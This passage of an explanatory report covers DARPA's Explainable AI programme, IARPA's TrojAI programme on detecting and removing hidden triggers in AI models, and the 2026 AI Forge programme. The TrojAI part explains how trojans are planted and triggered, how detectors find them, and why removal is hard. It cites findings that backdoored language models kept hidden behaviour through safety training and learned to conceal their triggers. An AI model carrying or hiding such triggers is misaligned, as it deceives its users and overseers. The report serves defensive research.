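Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

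## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, was the first large defence programme to study how AI decisions can be explained. DARPA paid eleven teams to build AI systems that could explain their decisions, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The researchers tested their work on about 12,700 people. DARPA had thus spent four years learning how hard it is to explain AI before the Pentagon decided in 2023 that "relevant personnel" must be able to explain its autonomous weapons.

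### Analysts and drone operators

David Gunning, the programme's first manager, briefed potential bidders in August 2016. His slides listed questions a user might ask an AI system, such as "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) defined the customer as an end user who depends on the system's decisions and needs to know the reasons for them. These users should be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. Trusting a system appropriately means relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

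Gunning expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. At those rates, eleven teams would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years.

He gave bidders two kinds of test problem. In the intelligence problem, an analyst searches a huge collection of video and other media. The AI flags a clip of two trucks loading cargo and explains why, and the analyst decides whether to pursue it or dismiss it as a false alarm. In the autonomy problem, an operator sends a drone on simulated missions, studies its explanations afterwards, and decides which tasks to give it next. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, these problems combined two jobs that mattered to the department with two important kinds of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

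Teams could modify a neural network so that it produced explanations, use a simpler kind of model that people can read, or infer a simpler approximation of a finished model from its inputs and outputs alone. DARPA thought it needed all three approaches because the most accurate methods seemed to be the hardest to explain. A chart in its call for proposals showed accuracy falling as explainability rose.

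The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticised this chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She pointed out that it was not based on data, and argued that belief in the trade-off had led many researchers not to try building an interpretable model. DARPA had openly labelled the explainability axis "notional", but some of its own results later supported those who doubted the trade-off. A Berkeley technique checked whether an image classifier was using the right evidence, and raised its accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. These figures come from *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, the programme's second manager.

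### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that what counts is whether an explanation helps a person, although it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically. The teams therefore had to run psychological experiments. The plan was to compare people who received full, partial or no explanations, and people who used a conventional system that could not explain itself. Researchers would measure users' satisfaction, their task performance, and whether they trusted the system at the right times. They would also test each user's "mental model" of how the system works, for example by asking what it would do next. Teams could earn "extra credit" for helping users correct the system's errors.

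The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, supplied the theory behind these measures. A good explanation improves the user's mental model, which should improve their performance and their judgement of when to trust the system. Any of these steps can fail, so the researchers had to measure each separately. DARPA also wanted the team to turn its theory into software that could predict how well an explanation would work. That proved too ambitious, and the team delivered descriptive models instead.

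Gunning had planned for the teams to face common test problems in the second half of the programme, but DARPA dropped this plan so that the teams could explore more subjects. The independent evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, instead scored the design of each team's user studies. This probably improved the studies, but it left no way to tell whose explanations worked best. XAI had no equivalent of the matching instruments that let Vela's seismologists compare records from different countries.

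The measures also didn't directly test whether an explanation was true. Users rated its accuracy, but they couldn't see what the model had done. Asking them to predict the system's behaviour is a partial check, since a false explanation will often lead to bad predictions.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

Oregon State University's team built a simple strategy game to test two kinds of explanation. An AI agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. On each turn, it must attack the object in one quadrant. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies.

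Before each turn, an ordinary agent of this type calculates a number, Q, for each possible action. Q is the total reward the agent expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The agent picks the action with the highest Q, but the number reveals nothing about the reasons. Oregon State therefore divided the rewards into six types, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and trained a separate neural network to predict each type. For a situation s and an action a,

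Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The user sees each part as a bar. Suppose that attacking a large fort has a bar of +60 for destroying enemies and one of −20 for harm to friends, while attacking a small fort has bars of +30 and −5. If the other bars are zero, the totals are 40 and 25, so the agent attacks the large fort. The user can see that the larger predicted gain from destroying enemies outweighed the greater predicted harm to friends. The bars show the same numbers that the agent adds up, so they always match the comparison behind its choice, but they do not explain why a network predicted +60.

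A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that affected a prediction. The researchers changed one thing about a game situation, for instance by removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30 per cent. They then ran the network again and subtracted the new prediction from the old one. If the prediction changed a lot, the object appeared in a bright colour on the map.

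### No clear winner

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) tested these explanations on 124 students with no training in AI. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The students tried to predict 14 of the agent's decisions, and saw any explanation of a decision only after predicting it. At the end they described how the agent made its choices.

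Students who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had seen none (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 such experiments). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement, but with only about 31 students per group, this doesn't prove that either was useless. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a clear difference.

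Students also noticed different things depending on which explanations they saw. The agent predicted penalties for hitting its friends even when it was attacking an enemy, a flaw the researchers called paranoia. It had learned to do this in training, when it sometimes made random moves and hit friends by accident. Only eight students noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Saliency maps seemed to be better at showing that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 students who mentioned this had seen them.

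The students found it harder to predict what the agent would do than to describe it, and they did not improve with practice. On some counterintuitive decisions, every group scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On three decisions, the students given both explanations did worst and those given none did best. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. An analyst using both explanations to work through a queue of video clips would also run short of time.

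The researchers suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent picture of its world. They built another agent that played a custom version of the game StarCraft II and predicted how the game would develop after each possible move. Users could explore these predictions as a branching tree. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, report a comparison in which 11 people saw this tree and 11 saw an agent without one. The first group made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. The sample is small, and a longer explanation gives people more to remark on.

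### After-action review

The team noticed that these participants had to invent their own method of studying the agent while also trying to understand it. To give users a method, Oregon State adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. In the Army's version, soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. In the version for AI, the user says what the agent should do next, watches what it does, uses the explanation to work out why, and writes down the lesson. After going through the decisions, the user draws conclusions about the agent as a whole.

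The team then ran a controlled experiment with people who knew this type of game but not AI. Everyone looked for ten flaws in the agent's reasoning with the same explanations, but only some followed the review. Those who did submitted an average of 13.2 problem reports each, compared with 6.3 for the others, and a larger share of their reports described real flaws. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* that participants who followed the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw.

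This is a large improvement from a simple change that an army already knows how to make. Both groups had full explanations, so the experiment shows that the review helps people who have explanations, but not how much the explanations contributed. Adding a third group that followed the review without explanations would have answered that question.

Studies by the other teams also found that the benefits depended on the situation. Turek reports that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but this is weak evidence of usefulness, because people may like an explanation that misleads them. For the same reason, Berkeley's finding that users trust a self-driving car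 more when it accepts their advice is good news only if the car deserves the trust. (Turek reports that advice also made the car safer.)

### The agent that memorised its moves

A team led by Charles River Analytics tried to explain an agent that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. The agent dodged enemies at the last moment and appeared to plan its route. The team wanted to be able to say, for example, that the agent had turned west to avoid an enemy and would have carried on if the enemy had not been there.

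The explanations made no sense, and the researchers spent a long time looking for errors in their software. They then tested the agent itself by removing enemies, moving the player or marking parts of the board as already visited. Its score fell sharply, even when the change made the game no harder. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that the agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations. They compare it to an actor who storms out because the script says so and has no idea what to do in a different scene.

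This failure was valuable because the researchers learned what the agent was actually doing by changing the situation and watching its response. A less careful team could have told users that the agent was avoiding enemies, a plausible explanation that they would probably have liked.

The team's later StarCraft II study was more encouraging. Players could command two groups of soldiers themselves or hand one to an AI helper. After receiving explanations, they understood the helper better and scored higher because they had learned when to use it. The team had first tried a more complicated scenario, but found that nobody could explain such an agent to a non-expert in the hour available.

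### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

Saliency maps are also popular for explaining image recognition. Researchers often compute these maps by a different method, calculating how much the model's score S for an answer such as "bird" would change if each pixel x changed slightly. The map is the gradient, ∂S/∂x. If a model has only two inputs and computes S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the map is (3, 0.5), so a small change to the first input changes the score six times as much as the same change to the second. A model with different weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would have a different map.

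Some researchers altered this calculation to get clearer pictures. Guided backpropagation, for instance, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Its maps trace the outline of a bird neatly, so people can easily believe that they show how the model recognised the bird.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the trained model's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. A map that explains the trained model should change beyond recognition. The plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture after the weights had been randomised.

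The researchers also trained models on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a zero might carry the label "seven". Such a model can memorise its training images, but does no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as though the model had recognised it. The researchers likened the methods that failed their tests to an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without using a model.

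Other methods gave mixed results. With "integrated gradients", the bird remained visible in the map after the researchers randomised several parts of the network, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. An analyst could easily have missed the difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found a weakness in the tests, because their results depend on the task. Its experiments used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and their maps for a trained model looked different from those for a random one. Failing the original test therefore does not prove that a method is useless for every task, though it does mean that a convincing picture isn't evidence. Researchers still use the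 test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image model.

Oregon State's game maps are less exposed to this problem, because they record how the agent's predictions change when someone alters the input. But the programme's user-centred measures would not reliably have caught a bad map, because a user who finds a neat outline clear and helpful will rate it highly whether or not the model used the outline.

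### How the choice of customer affected the research

DARPA designed XAI for users such as an analyst who has hundreds of clips to review and wants an explanation in the form of a sentence or a highlighted picture. Gunning told bidders to explain high-level decisions that would mean something to the end user. An engineer repairing a model needs to know which of its parts cause an error, but a team could do well in XAI's evaluations without discovering how a model worked inside.

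Some teams did study models' internal parts, usually to get material for explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update by Gunning (2017), describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched individual units of an image-recognition network with things people can name. Their partners at Raytheon BBN planned to turn these labels into sentences explaining, for instance, that an object is a bicycle because it has wheels and handlebars. Such an explanation is easy to understand, but only a causal test could show whether the network used the wheels to identify the bicycle or merely detected them.

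Researchers who look for the parts of a language model that respond to Danish text are continuing this kind of labelling. DARPA deserves only some of the credit, since Gunning and Aha acknowledge that techniques for linking concepts to parts of a network already existed when they planned the programme. The Charles River team's method of adding or removing a concept and recording the effect also resembles the causal tests that researchers now run on models' internal parts. They usually judge an account of a model's internals by such tests, and much less often by whether an analyst finds it helpful.

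XAI had one direct link to a security problem. A Carnegie Mellon tool helped people spot image classifiers with hidden triggers, using models from IARPA's TrojAI programme. According to Turek, a person using this tool in September 2020 did better than the automated detectors of the time.

### Explanations for users in 2025 and 2026

Testing explanations with people, as the programme required, has not become normal practice. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7 per cent, had validated their methods with people. They had expected 30 or 40 per cent. A keyword search will miss some user studies, and not every paper is about helping non-experts, but even among papers that claimed their methods were interpretable to humans, half had not tested this with people. User studies are slow and expensive, and XAI's teams ran them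 because DARPA required and funded them.

Methods from the programme's time also face criticism for confusing correlation with causation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes this criticism of LIME, a popular tool that builds a simple approximation of a model from its inputs and outputs. It warns that explanations can highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the predicted outcome. It also objects that AI models often rely on patterns instead of causal laws. For example, models trained on the orbits of planets can fail to apply Newton's laws to new problems.

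Whether a model relies on correlations is a separate question from whether an explanation of the model is causally true. A model that identifies tanks by the mud around them relies on a correlation, but "it looked at the mud" may be a true causal explanation of what the model did. A user can act on such an explanation only if it is both true and easy to understand, and XAI mostly measured whether people understood the explanations. The 2026 programme AI Forge uses the term "operational interpretability", which suggests that defence funders still begin with the user's task.

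## IARPA's search for hidden behaviour in AI models

A trojaned AI model behaves normally until someone shows it the trigger, so explaining its ordinary decisions won't expose the trojan. IARPA's TrojAI programme therefore paid researchers to inspect the models themselves. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how a test team built 19,264 models, planted trojans in about half and challenged the researchers to identify which. In most rounds the best detectors scored above 0.9, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Detectors achieved perfect scores on large language models, but that test included only 12 models. Removing a trojan proved much harder than detecting one.

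### Inspecting a model that someone else trained

IARPA's web page for its TrojAI programme gives the example of a model that classifies people in pictures as soldiers or civilians by their clothing. An adversary could train it to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model's users would notice the mistakes.

GCN's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019) called it impossible to clean and secure the whole training process. Developers use public data sets too large to inspect and often start from a model published by a stranger. IARPA therefore asked for software that could examine a finished model for hidden behaviour. An agency would need the same software before installing an open-weight model from a country it distrusts.

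IARPA announced the project in December 2018, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019), and briefed potential bidders the following February. The Army Research Office issued the solicitation jointly with IARPA and listed the work as basic scientific research. Research began in 2020 under four lead organisations: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme and added the harder goal of removing trojans without damaging the models.

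### Hidden models and a public leaderboard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. For each round it published some models and identified which ones had hidden behaviour, so the teams could develop their detectors. It kept a second set on its own server for scoring, and usually a third set to check whether teams had tuned their software to the second.

Teams submitted software rather than answers because IARPA wanted a tool that worked unaided, and researchers given the test models could have examined suspicious ones by hand. NIST ran the software on a machine with no internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit again roughly every 12 hours.

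The rounds began with image classification in June 2020 and moved on to text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, in April 2024, large language models. NIST gave the teams 1,000 practice models for the first round and 12 for the April 2024 round.

Building a fair test was difficult. Badly trained models make strange mistakes, as models with hidden behaviour do, so a detector could score well by spotting poor training. The test team tried to prevent this by making every model accurate. It also trained models from scratch where it could, because models adapted from a single published original are easier to check. A detector can subtract the original and look for oddities in what changed. Training language models from scratch cost too much, so every model in the language rounds was an adaptation.

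### Scoring a detector

A detector estimates the probability p that a model contains a trojan. NIST originally ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average over all models of a penalty equal to −ln p for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. Lower scores are better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that.

Suppose two detectors examine the same six models:

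| Model | Truth | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trojan | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Trojan | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Trojan | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Clean | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 5 | Clean | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 6 | Clean | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Both detectors wrongly rate model 3 as probably clean and model 4 as probably trojaned. Detector A's cross-entropy is 0.44. Detector B's is 1.18, worse than if it had answered 0.5 for every model, because it gave extreme probabilities in both wrong answers. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores but did not help them find more trojans.

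NIST later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. The table has three trojaned models and three clean ones, which makes nine pairs. Both detectors order every pair correctly except model 3 and model 4, so each has an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89.

An agency would still have to choose the probability at which to flag a model. With a threshold of 0.5, detector A catches two of the three trojans and wrongly flags one clean model. At 0.35, it catches all three and still wrongly flags only that clean model. AUC doesn't show which threshold to use, and it doesn't measure whether the detector identified the trigger.

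### Weight analysis

Some detectors look for traces of a trojan in a model's weights, without running the model. The defender starts with a collection of models known to be clean or trojaned and summarises the weights in each layer, for example by their largest, smallest and average values and their spread. The summary may also include singular values, which measure how strongly a layer amplifies different patterns in its input. The defender then trains a simple classifier to recognise trojaned models from these summaries, and applies it to the model being tested.

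Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found one reason this can work. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger is meant to make the classifier label any picture a "speed limit" sign, that row must respond to a far wider range of patterns than the others, and training tends to build up positive weights in it. Suppose the rows for five kinds of sign add up to 10, 11, 12, 13 and 21. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour (8) by the whole range (11), giving 0.73. The closer the result is to 1, the more the row stands out. Clean models vary too, so the defender needs examples of them to decide which results are suspicious.

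The units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without affecting what the model does, so two equivalent models can list their weights in different orders, which makes them harder to compare. One team sorted the weights by size before comparing them, which raised its AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of digit-recognition models that had started from random weights. On a group of TrojAI image models adapted from published ones, sorting reduced the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because the weights were already in matching order and their positions carried useful information.

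Weight analysis is fast. ICSI's detector processed an entire malware round in about ten minutes. But the method needs many known examples, and it works less well on bigger models, where many tiny changes can add up to a trojan. It also produces only a probability, which gives a security officer little evidence to show a supplier who denies that a model contains a trojan.

### Trigger inversion

The other family tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a typical search goes like this:

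1. Take some clean pictures and choose one answer that an attacker might have wanted, such as "speed limit".
2. Add a small patch to every picture and calculate how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's score for that answer. This is the same kind of gradient that researchers use to draw saliency maps.
3. Adjust the patch to raise the score, with a penalty for making the patch bigger.
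4. Repeat until the patch changes most of the model's answers to "speed limit", or until the search stalls.
5. Do the same for the other possible answers, and compare the results.

A tiny patch that makes a model classify nearly every picture as a speed limit sign suggests that the model has a trojan. The defender can apply the patch again and see the same error, which is much better evidence than an unusual set of weights.

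The search can be slow because a model may have more than 100 possible answers. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, cut the time by 62 to 99 per cent by concentrating on the answers whose patches were shrinking fastest. The problem was worse for object detection, where one picture contains many objects and possible positions. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising positions early.

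Text needs a different approach because words cannot be changed in small steps. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, replaces the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually adjusts the weights. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the words with the largest final weights. Its AUC was around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models.

### Results by round

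The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each family in selected rounds. A dash means they list no result for that family.

| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 0.95 | – |
| January 2022 | Several text tasks | 0.92 | 0.77 |
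| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions | – | 0.97 |
| November 2023 | Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | – |

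The final report calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", and the mixed results in the table justify the qualification. Trigger inversion was clearly ahead on object detection in February 2023, when the models were more varied, but weight analysis won the September 2022 image round. The report also uses the term loosely, since it counts SRI's detector for game-playing agents as trigger inversion. That detector measures how small changes in what the agent sees would affect its next move, and never reconstructs a trigger.

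High scores in one round often didn't carry over to the next. NIST took the detectors from three image-classification rounds and tested them on the other rounds' models. Many did badly, although the task was the same. Moving from images to text took substantial new work. One team's detectors, however, became more general with each round, and SRI's game detector reached 0.98 in a new set of game worlds without any adjustment. Later analysis found that many detectors worked on unfamiliar model designs but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the number of passes through the data. An agency rarely knows these settings for a model it has downloaded.

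Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. This is a practical reason to fund competing groups, although the benefit was less reliable on the models NIST had held back.

### Why perfect scores on language models were misleading

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection obsolete. Yet four teams had a perfect AUC in the April 2024 round because of the kind of trojan NIST had planted.

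Each trojan in that round made the model produce a fixed sentence. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence will assign high probability to the rest of it once given the first word. Purdue's BAIT detector uses this to find trojans without searching for the trigger. It adds a possible first word after a range of ordinary questions, lets the model continue, and repeats this for every word in the vocabulary. The continuation normally depends on the question, so if "Send" is followed by "all files to Bob" whatever the question was, the model probably has a trojan.

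BAIT also averaged 0.98 across 125 language models, most of them built by BAIT's developers, while adapted versions of older methods averaged 0.61. So the older methods failed, and BAIT succeeded on a narrow type of trojan. It is less clear how BAIT would find a trojan that does not produce a fixed sentence, such as one that makes a model condescending whenever the trigger appears. Researchers have also planted trojans triggered by a whole topic, such as computer science, rather than a fixed phrase.

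The April 2024 test set was also small. A detector that misjudges one model in five would still get all 12 right about 7 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power 12). Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tried the four perfect detectors on 12 more models whose trojans were less reliable, working less than 95 per cent of the time. Their results varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. A saboteur might be quite happy with a trojan that works only sometimes, if thousands of people use the model. (Weaker trojans did little harm to detection in the August 2023 question-answering round, where the median AUC fell by less than 0.05.)

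The largest model in the TrojAI programme had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The programme did not test models that reason at length before answering or AI agents that act on their own.

### Trojans that nobody planted

Detectors also wrongly flagged some clean models. In most of the first ten rounds, at least half the teams misjudged between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models. One possible cause is a "natural trojan", a shortcut that a model picks up from its training data. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may label any animal on grass a cow. The final report gives the hypothetical example of an AI that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could hide a base from it by building a pitch, without altering the model.

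Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for such weaknesses in a model that classifies buildings in satellite images. Its error rate on military facilities differed significantly for pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock. The researchers had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates such differences, but this one had a z-score of 14, too large to be explained that way (the usual threshold for significance is 2).

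The laboratory also tested whether natural trojans had distorted the scores in the September 2022 image round. It designed patches to fool the models and found that clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable, except where a patch had reproduced the planted trigger. No other patch resembling the planted triggers worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted ones almost always worked. The laboratory concluded that natural trojans had not interfered with the scores. An agency deciding whether to use a model should still worry about an 80 per cent failure rate, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

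### Removing a trojan

Even if an agency could detect every trojan, it couldn't use the models that contained them. Some trojans can also escape every practical test, as Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 under standard cryptographic assumptions. A treatment that worked on any model would make detection unnecessary.

TrojAI measured how well a treatment removed a trojan by its "fidelity", which is the share of the trojan's success rate that the treatment eliminates multiplied by the share of the model's normal accuracy that survives. If a trigger worked 90 per cent of the time before treatment and 18 per cent afterwards, while accuracy fell from 80 to 72 per cent, fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

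Some treatments retrain the model on clean data or delete suspicious units. Selective Amnesia, from a team at Peraton and Indiana University, first retrains the model on randomly labelled examples to erase both its original task and the trojan, then trains it on the task again. Other treatments leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs. SRI achieved a fidelity of at least 0.94 on image classifiers with a second network that corrects the model's internal activity as it runs.

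The best fidelity score on language models was 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time. An entry under the name of NIST's sample software scored 0.45, so the winner had not achieved much. Test sets include clean models, which earn high marks if the treatment does nothing. Another entry cut the triggers' success rate to about 40 per cent, but its models then scored 25 per cent on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is the score expected from guessing.

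Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove hidden behaviours. The final report cites the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which such behaviours survived several kinds of safety training. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the hidden behaviour harder to detect.

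### Looking for the trojan inside the model

The Software Engineering Institute also asked whether interpretability methods could show how a trojan works. It tried sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise, and some did seem to represent concepts such as music or quantities.

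The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with one containing a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". They recorded which features were active in texts with and without the trigger, and calculated the overlap. If features A, B and C are active in one case and B, C and D in the other, two of the four are shared and the overlap is 0.5. A feature for the trojan should have reduced the overlap in the trojaned model only when "playfully" appeared. But the overlap also fell for "talkative", a harmless word included as a control, so the researchers could not conclude that they had found the trojan.

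Linear probes did better. A probe is a simple test for whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. Suppose the activity consists of just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) when the trojan is active and (1, 1) when it isn't. The difference, (2, 0), is the direction that separates the two cases. To classify new activity such as (2.8, 0.5), the probe multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 0.5 = 5.6. The two averages score 6 and 2 by the same calculation. Since 5.6 is above their midpoint of 4, the probe classifies the trojan as active.

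The institute trained probes on trojans in 40 language models. The best probe for each trojan had a median AUC of 0.993, and performance usually levelled off after the fourth of the model's 32 layers. Probes averaged 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the hidden response immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the response could come at any later point.

These results don't provide a way to search for unknown trojans, because the researchers needed the trigger to train the probes. An agency could still use a probe to detect when someone is using a trojan it already knows about. Without a causal test, the probes also don't show that the model uses the information in those early layers.

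Reconstructed triggers raise a similar problem, since they often look like coloured noise. The institute built a tool called FEUD that describes the noise in words and then has an image generator redraw it. In a 2024 competition, people chose the trigger from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92 per cent of the time but elephant skin only 5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. For a trigger based on jaguar fur, the tool described a dog standing in grass with a toy. An analyst who saw only the redrawn picture could easily think the trigger was a dog.

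### Fewer outsiders than IARPA had hoped

IARPA also wanted researchers it didn't fund to compete, and anyone from a registered institution could submit a detector. According to the final report, the programme engaged the wider research community less than hoped. The entry requirements probably put some people off. Competitors had to package experimental code to run unattended on a government server, and a mistake could take several ten-minute cycles to diagnose. The models for one language-model round took up 318 gigabytes.

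The published models have been more useful to outsiders than the competition. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offers the practice models from an October 2024 language-model round to anyone. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) uses TrojAI's models as one of its harder tests and compares detectors on average scanning time as well as accuracy. The AI Forge programme has since set its own challenge on data poisoning, a common way of planting trojans.

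## AI Forge: a joint programme for interpretability, control and robustness

AI Forge is an American research programme that will pay university teams to make AI systems easier to understand, control and defend against attack. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in June 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Military and intelligence officials supply the problems, AI companies supply models and computing power, and the universities do the research. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in June 2025, and is now officially NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

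### The argument for public money

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 policy memo, argued for government funding before the programme existed. Its author noted that agencies want to use AI in high-stakes work but can't tell when it will fail. A model may reason from outdated facts after an alliance has shifted, leak secrets it memorised in training, or obey a cleverly worded prompt that gets around its safeguards. The author thought that understanding models' internals better would help with all of these. Engineers can already edit a fact inside a model or make the model forget it, but the change tends to damage performance elsewhere. If they knew how the model stored the fact, they could remove it with less damage.

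Much of the memo's urgency comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared the goal of interpretability research to an MRI scan for AI. Amodei estimated that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years, while the memo cited forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. If both were right, the government would have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and holding them back while rivals advanced.

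The author also acknowledged two sceptics, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argued that a large model is a complex system whose behaviour can't be reduced to parts simple enough for a person to follow. They thought years of trying had produced little of practical use, and preferred to study broader patterns in a model's activity.

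The two sides disagree partly about how much of a model someone must understand for the knowledge to be useful. The sceptics' objection is strong when the goal is to guarantee that a model hides nothing dangerous, which would require explaining nearly all of it, since the danger could be in any part left unexplained. An engineer who wants to know why a model made one particular mistake needs to understand much less. The TrojAI results fit this division fairly well, because sparse autoencoders did not isolate a trojan, while simple probes were very good at detecting trojans the researchers already knew about.

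The memo proposed that the government pay for basic research through grants, prizes and tax credits, and sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. These partners would attack systems intended for high-stakes use, then study the weaknesses they found. The most unusual proposal was that agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI.

An agency would do this by treating its ignorance of a model's workings as a cost. Suppose one company offers an opaque model for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency puts the extra risk of the opaque model at $2 million, the second bid wins. But someone has to estimate that $2 million. The author conceded that models are currently hard to rank by interpretability and that standard measures might be premature. Without such measures, a company could gain more by disputing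 its ranking than by making its model easier to understand.

### From the Action Plan to the January workshop

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan. According to Breaking Defense, the plan acknowledged that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and NSF.

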